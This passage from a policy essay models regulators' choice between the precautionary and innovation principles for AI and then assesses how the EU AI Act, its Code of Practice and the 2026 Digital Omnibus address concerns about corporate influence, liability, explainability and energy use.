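| Cost of a missed harm, compared with a wrongful block | d | Threshold x* | Safe systems blocked | Harmful systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
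| 100 times | 1 | −1.91 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 100 times | 3 | 0.70 | 24% | 99% |
| Equal | 1 | 2.70 | 0.35% | 4.5% |
| Equal | 3 | 2.23 | 1.3% | 78% |

When the science is poor (d = 1), the regulator who fears missed harm blocks nearly everything, and the other allows nearly everything. They agree that 10% of systems are harmful, they have the same test results, and both are minimising expected loss. They disagree only about how bad each kind of mistake is, though an outsider might think that one was hysterical and the other reckless.

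Better science brings the two defaults much closer. At d = 3, the gap between the shares of safe systems they block falls from about 97 percentage points to 23, and the gap for harmful systems falls from about 95 to 21. With no useful evidence (d = 0), the choice depends only on the odds that a system is harmful and how bad each kind of error is. With nine safe systems for every harmful one, the regulator should block them all if a missed harm is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful block, and otherwise allow them all.

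The model also makes Kuziemski's maxim more precise. A lack of evidence of harm can be good evidence of safety, but only if the test is strong. Suppose a system scores 0, the expected score for a safe system. If the test is weak (d = 1), the chance that the system is harmful falls only from 10% to about 6%, so he is right that finding nothing proves little. If the test is strong (d = 3), the chance falls to about 0.1%.

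So neither principle is a good default for all AI. A bad film recommendation does little harm and the user can ignore it, so it makes sense to permit such systems by default. For a system that might help someone start a pandemic, precaution is the better starting point even if the chance is small, because the harm would be so severe. Credit scoring and hiring systems fall in between, but regulators can already test them. Kuziemski's proposal is most persuasive for the extreme risks he mentions only briefly, and ITIF's is most persuasive for the ordinary software that makes up most of its examples.

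### What the model leaves out

The regulator needs numbers for the losses, and people will dispute them. A worker who might lose a job and a company that might lose a market will give different numbers, and the model provides no way to choose between them. Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything else. If someone treats human extinction, or a limit on the freedom to invent, as infinitely bad, the threshold moves to one extreme and no test result can change the decision. Two people who hold opposite views of this kind cannot compromise within the model.

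A single score may also make the evidence look more neutral than it is. Companies often test their own products and can choose tests they expect to pass. The public may then reasonably treat d as close to zero, even if experts think it is higher.

General-purpose models are harder to assess, because a regulator has to know what a system is for to estimate how bad a mistake would be. A program that reads eye scans has few uses, but a large language model can write letters, give medical advice, produce software and help with fraud, and its users will find uses that the developer never thought of. Nobody can list all of these uses, let alone estimate how bad each mistake would be.

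One response is to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024), a think tank, argued that risk frameworks derived from the precautionary principle fit older data-driven systems better than models like ChatGPT, and that case-based rules for particular applications would probably work better. ITIF had recommended regulation by sector in 2019. Such rules work well for problems like bad credit decisions, because regulators of medicine or finance already know their fields. They are weaker against deliberate misuse, because a dangerous ability may be present in the model before anyone builds an application on it, and a criminal who misuses it will not register with the sector's regulator.

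### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox gives regulators an option between blocking a system and releasing it to everyone. A company tries out an innovation for a limited time in a controlled setting while the authorities supervise. Britain's financial regulator popularized the term when it opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016. In 2024 the country's medicines regulator started the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices.

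In the model, a sandbox reduces the loss from a missed harm, because a small trial limits the damage a harmful system can do. It also raises d by producing evidence before the regulator makes the larger decision. That evidence can support either approval or refusal, so a sandbox that never leads to a refusal is probably marketing systems more than testing them.

Both sides can accept this. ITIF itself asks governments to encourage pilot programmes. One of its examples is iBorderCtrl, a system that Hungary, Latvia and Greece were testing at their borders. It analysed 38 facial gestures while travellers answered questions, and referred those who failed to a human guard. The pilot could not stop anyone from crossing, which protected travellers from the worst consequences of a mistake. But the system still assessed their honesty from their faces, and many people would object to that in a trial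 of any size.

The European Commission has tried to answer the suspicion that sandboxes are a way around the law. Along with the European Innovation Act, it proposed a recommendation to member states on how to design and run them. It says in its *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* that their purpose is not deregulation. A sandbox may temporarily exempt a company from specified rules, but safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights must remain in place.

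Sandboxes are also poor at detecting some of the harms that concern Kuziemski. A trial with 500 users can show that a program gives worse answers to women, but not what happens to wages when every employer buys it or whether one company will end up controlling the market, because those effects appear only at full scale. A trial of a general-purpose model can also cover only the uses that someone thought to include. If the developer then publishes the model for anyone to download, the authorities cannot recall it.

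### The evidence dilemma

Governments still face Kuziemski's original problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and most recently published in February 2026, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about new risks and about what reduces them arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprotected.

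This states the problem more fairly than Kuziemski does, because it includes the danger of acting too soon, whereas he wrote as if a government could err only by waiting.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggest a way to make the dilemma less severe. They value evidence but warn that governments that demand too much of it before acting will neglect some risks. They also point out that industries have used such demands to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. This history is a better argument for Kuziemski's suspicion of corporate interests than any he gave, although a company's motive for asking for evidence doesn't make the request unreasonable.

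They propose regulating first for the sake of learning. They list 15 goals, among them registering models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such rules would make companies disclose what they know without making them prove that their products are safe. The rules would raise d in the model, usually at a much lower cost than a ban.

ITIF's supporters have reason to accept some of these rules, since a government can't target proven problems if nobody is recording them. They would still object to the paperwork, which is hardest on small companies, and a long list of reporting duties could become the kind of barrier ITIF complains about. Supporters of precaution worry that incident reports come only after harm has happened. Such reports are most useful for frequent, limited failures, such as wrongful refusals of credit. For a catastrophe that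 might happen only once, regulators would have to rely on pre-release tests for dangerous abilities and decide what to do if the results are inconclusive.

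## How far does the EU AI Act do what the essay asked?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers most of the issues Kuziemski raised. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU chose binding rules. There is no known evidence that the essay influenced the Act, and none of the commentators below compares the two, so any resemblance shows only that Kuziemski and the legislators had similar worries.

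### The Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring and most attempts to read employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight, among other things, before companies may sell them. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products like medical devices. Others are high-risk because their uses appear in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All other systems are free of duties under the Act. An estimate from the time of the proposal, which the European Commission still quotes, put these at 85% of all AI systems.

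The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, since a large language model has no single use by which to classify it. These developers must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems, which address most of Kuziemski's requests, do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

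| Kuziemski's request | Closest provision | Start |
|---|---|---|
| More influence for weaker voices | Advisory forum (Article 67) | Members appointed June 2026 |
| Responsibility on the makers | Risk management (Article 9), checked under Article 43 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explainability | Articles 13 and 86 | Article 13 as above; Article 86 in August 2026, at least on paper |
| Comparison of several options | None | – |
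| Attention to the environment | Energy documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI); codes of conduct (Article 95) | August 2025; the codes are voluntary |

### Weaker voices

Kuziemski hoped that precaution would reduce corporate influence on the debate about AI. He named the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, and The Future Society, then based at Harvard's Kennedy School, as organisations already working in this spirit. Neither is an obvious example of a weaker voice in that debate.

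The Act is more specific. The European Commission's *Article 67* page gives the rules for an advisory forum whose members must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small companies and others. The Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* says that more than 700 candidates applied and 174 got seats. The Commission announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* reports that 35 organisations and researchers had earlier asked for a timetable and called the forum the only formal mechanism for including civil society in carrying out the Act.

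The forum's power is limited. It writes opinions when the Commission or the board of national authorities asks for them, and neither has to follow its advice. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains, the Commission must consult the forum before asking for new standards. This may be the forum's most useful right.

Much of the real decision-making happens in technical standards. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard sets out how to measure it. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the authorities presume that it has met the corresponding legal requirement. Private associations write these standards, and charities and small firms often lack the time and money to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of the members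 of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies and consultancies. Some of that is unavoidable, because many of the people who know how to test these systems work for the companies that build them, but it is still the imbalance Kuziemski complained about, in a less visible part of the process.

The Act does almost nothing for countries outside Europe. Article 67 reserves no seats for them on the advisory forum. Yet the Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a developer in Nairobi may have to follow rules that Kenyans had no part in making. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out much of what worried Kuziemski about dual-use technology.

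### Responsibility on the makers

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (normally the company that develops it) has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and show that the system complies with the Act. These duties apply even if no authority has evidence that the system is dangerous. This is close to the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement, but it covers only listed uses. That limit is consistent with the Commission's refusal in 2000 to reverse the burden of proof for everything.

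In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers check their own proof of compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls this procedure "internal control" and says it involves no outside body. A company that sells hiring software, for example, certifies its own product. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider needs an independent assessor unless it has fully applied recognised standards or specifications. Medical devices and similar products go through their existing approval procedures, which often include outside inspection. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other areas if self-assessment works badly and there are enough assessors.

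Self-assessment does little to address Kuziemski's distrust of corporate influence, although it is cheaper and quicker than outside assessment and a company that lies about the result risks a fine. A provider may even conclude that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must document that conclusion and register the system.

The Act deals better with companies that build on somebody else's model. Under amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give, and can face a fine if it does not. This helps small companies that rent a large model they cannot inspect. Under an exception in a related rule, the original provider of an ordinary AI system owes no help to a company that adapts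 it for a high-risk use if the provider had clearly ruled out such a change.

Kuziemski's idea has fared worse on compensating people for harm than on preventing it. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect agreement on it.

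That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

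The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination as such, so if a program unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person has to rely on other laws. Manufacturers can also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, unless a member state has removed this defence. When the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss, which Kuziemski wanted the makers to bear.

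### Explanations, and what they cost

Kuziemski's only concrete demand was explainability. He expected it to change companies' incentives, prevent "blackboxing" and help the public sector catch up with private technology.

The Act contains two different duties. One, set out in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", information that helps to explain its output. A bank using the system would get these instructions, but a customer it rejected would not.

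Article 86 gives the customer a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that it successfully called for this right. The duty to explain falls on the bank, not on the company that wrote the program, which is closer to ITIF's position than to Kuziemski's.

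It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Until then, people mostly depend on the GDPR. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice did much to clarify the regulation's duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different personal data would have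 changed the outcome might help. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

This ruling gives Kuziemski more of what he wanted than the AI Act has so far. An analysis published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR right. But the GDPR right is aimed at solely automated decisions, and Article 86 also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final decision with the program's help.

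ITIF objects that explainability reduces accuracy, because the best systems are often too complicated to explain. For tables of data such as credit records, the evidence is mostly against this. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that models simple enough to read can often match black boxes on such data. In a 2025 paper, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven interpretable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Credit scoring and hiring, the most important examples here, often use such data.

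ITIF's argument is stronger for images and language, where the most accurate systems are large neural networks and replacing them with a short list of rules would lose a lot of accuracy. But neither Article 86 nor the GDPR requires that. A company can keep its complicated model and explain an individual decision afterwards, without losing accuracy. That explanation may be plausible but wrong, since a second program may have generated it from a rough approximation of the model. For a cancer scan, many patients would sensibly accept a well-tested system that is more accurate but less explicable. A rejected job applicant has more use for reasons, because they can help to show whether the rejection was lawful.

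### Energy, and the missing alternatives

Kuziemski complained that policymakers neglected AI's environmental impact. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024), developers of general-purpose models must document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption", but the Act doesn't limit that consumption. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used.

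Other environmental measures are voluntary or unfinished. *Energy and resource efficiency*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 95 encourages codes of conduct on reducing AI's environmental impact. It adds that the standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards the Commission requested, so there are no detailed requirements yet for documenting efficiency. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has also consulted on how to measure energy use and on a possible energy and emissions label. The International Energy Agency, quoted by the Bundesnetzagentur, estimates that data centres used up to 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, though not all of it for AI, and expects their demand to double by 2030.

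The Act does not require the comparison of several options that Kuziemski wanted. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, including who might be harmed and what they would do about it. They do not have to consider whether a simpler program, or no program, would do the job with less harm. This requirement would probably have been among the easiest of his proposals to add.

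### Is the Act precautionary?

Commentators disagree about how far the Act follows the precautionary principle. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, says the EU has officially applied the principle to AI through the Act. Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, sees the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality, so that low-risk AI avoids undue burdens. Kim Kaivanto, an economist who combines the precautionary and innovation principles in a signal-detection model, says the innovation principle guided the Act.

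The Act's legal basis and wording give little support to the strongest precautionary reading of it. The Act is based on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, not on the environmental article that contains the precautionary principle. Articles 13, 43, 67 and 86, which address several of Kuziemski's requests, contain no reference to precaution.

The Act also differs from the essay in method. To sort systems into risk categories, legislators have to believe that they can rank the risks, whereas precaution is for dangers that nobody can yet rank. When legislators put hiring software in the high-risk category, they were responding to a harm that researchers had already observed and could measure, and lawyers usually call that prevention rather than precaution.

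Some critics doubt that the legislators could rank the risks either. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written with support from the technology industry group CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) questions whether the Act deserves to be called risk-based. Ebers criticises the Act for not comparing risks with benefits, making limited use of empirical evidence and relying on closed, pre-defined categories. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman studied the Commission's 2021 proposal and found that it departed from earlier EU rules on health and the environment. The risks in the proposal were violations of human rights, which are hard to quantify. Grozdanovski and De Cooman also asked what evidence, if any, the Commission had gathered from its public consultations.

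These criticisms describe the Act accurately, but not all of them are faults. Experiments can't determine how bad an unfair rejection is compared with a slow hiring process, so it is reasonable for an elected parliament to decide. The closed categories are a more serious fault. Rangone and Megale, in *Risks Without Rights?*, warn that a risk-based approach fixed in advance may become obsolete, and they say this has already happened with the spread of large language models. The Commission can add uses to Annex III and must review the list every year, but it can only add uses that someone has already thought of.

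Bronwyn Howell makes this point most forcefully in her 2024 critique of precautionary risk frameworks for the American Enterprise Institute. She argues that an assessor can list the likely errors of an older data-driven system and estimate how often each will occur, but that a language model has too many uses for such a list. Howell is right about Annex III, but her argument is a stronger objection to ranking by risk than to precaution. If nobody can list the dangers, a cautious regulator has more reason to test a model before release and monitor it afterwards.

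### The Code of Practice

The clearest appeal to precaution is outside the Act itself, in the voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the Act. The recitals of the Code's Safety and Security chapter recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The one practical consequence they draw is that developers should consider where adoption and research are heading when they identify risks, as well as what models do now.

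The chapter's commitments go further. Signatories must decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. If a model's risk is not acceptable under those criteria, they may not simply go ahead with it. This is a workable answer to inconclusive tests, because doubt about the results counts against release. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

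The chapter's weakness is that each company writes its own criteria. Signing is also optional, and Meta refused, though the Act's own duties on systemic risk still bind it. The European Parliament and Council note that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not require authorities to presume that a company has complied. Even so, the chapter applies precaution to extreme risks, where the case for it is strongest and where Kuziemski offered the least detail.

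### The Digital Omnibus

Europe has delayed the rules for everyday harms. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law moved the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

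The European Parliament and Council give practical reasons for the delay. They say that the standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had first proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline 16 months after the original date for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for products. The legislators dropped the flexible start and made those deadlines the fixed dates. This gave companies more certainty, but it also made the delay as long as the Commission's proposal allowed.

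The European Parliament's research service found that views on the Omnibus "diverge sharply", as NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* reports, and some critics thought the final compromise did not simplify enough. Digital rights groups had attacked the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law as a rollback of people's protections.

The delay has some justification. A company that has to assess its own hiring software without an agreed test can declare almost anything compliant, so enforcing the duty in August 2026 might have added paperwork and done little for safety. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws also still apply. But the legislators put off protection because the technical work was unfinished, without claiming to have learned that these systems were safer than they had thought. Kuziemski's main point was that policy cannot wait for such work to be finished.

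A transitional rule makes the effects of the delay worse. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays essentially unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, but other systems have no such deadline. This gives a company with a doubtful product a reason to launch it before December 2027, the opposite of the incentive cautious legislators would have wanted.

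The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers apps built for the purpose, as well as general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them without major technical changes. This makes providers responsible for other people's foreseeable misuse, much as Kuziemski proposed. But the ban came after the apps had spread widely and harmed many people, mostly women.
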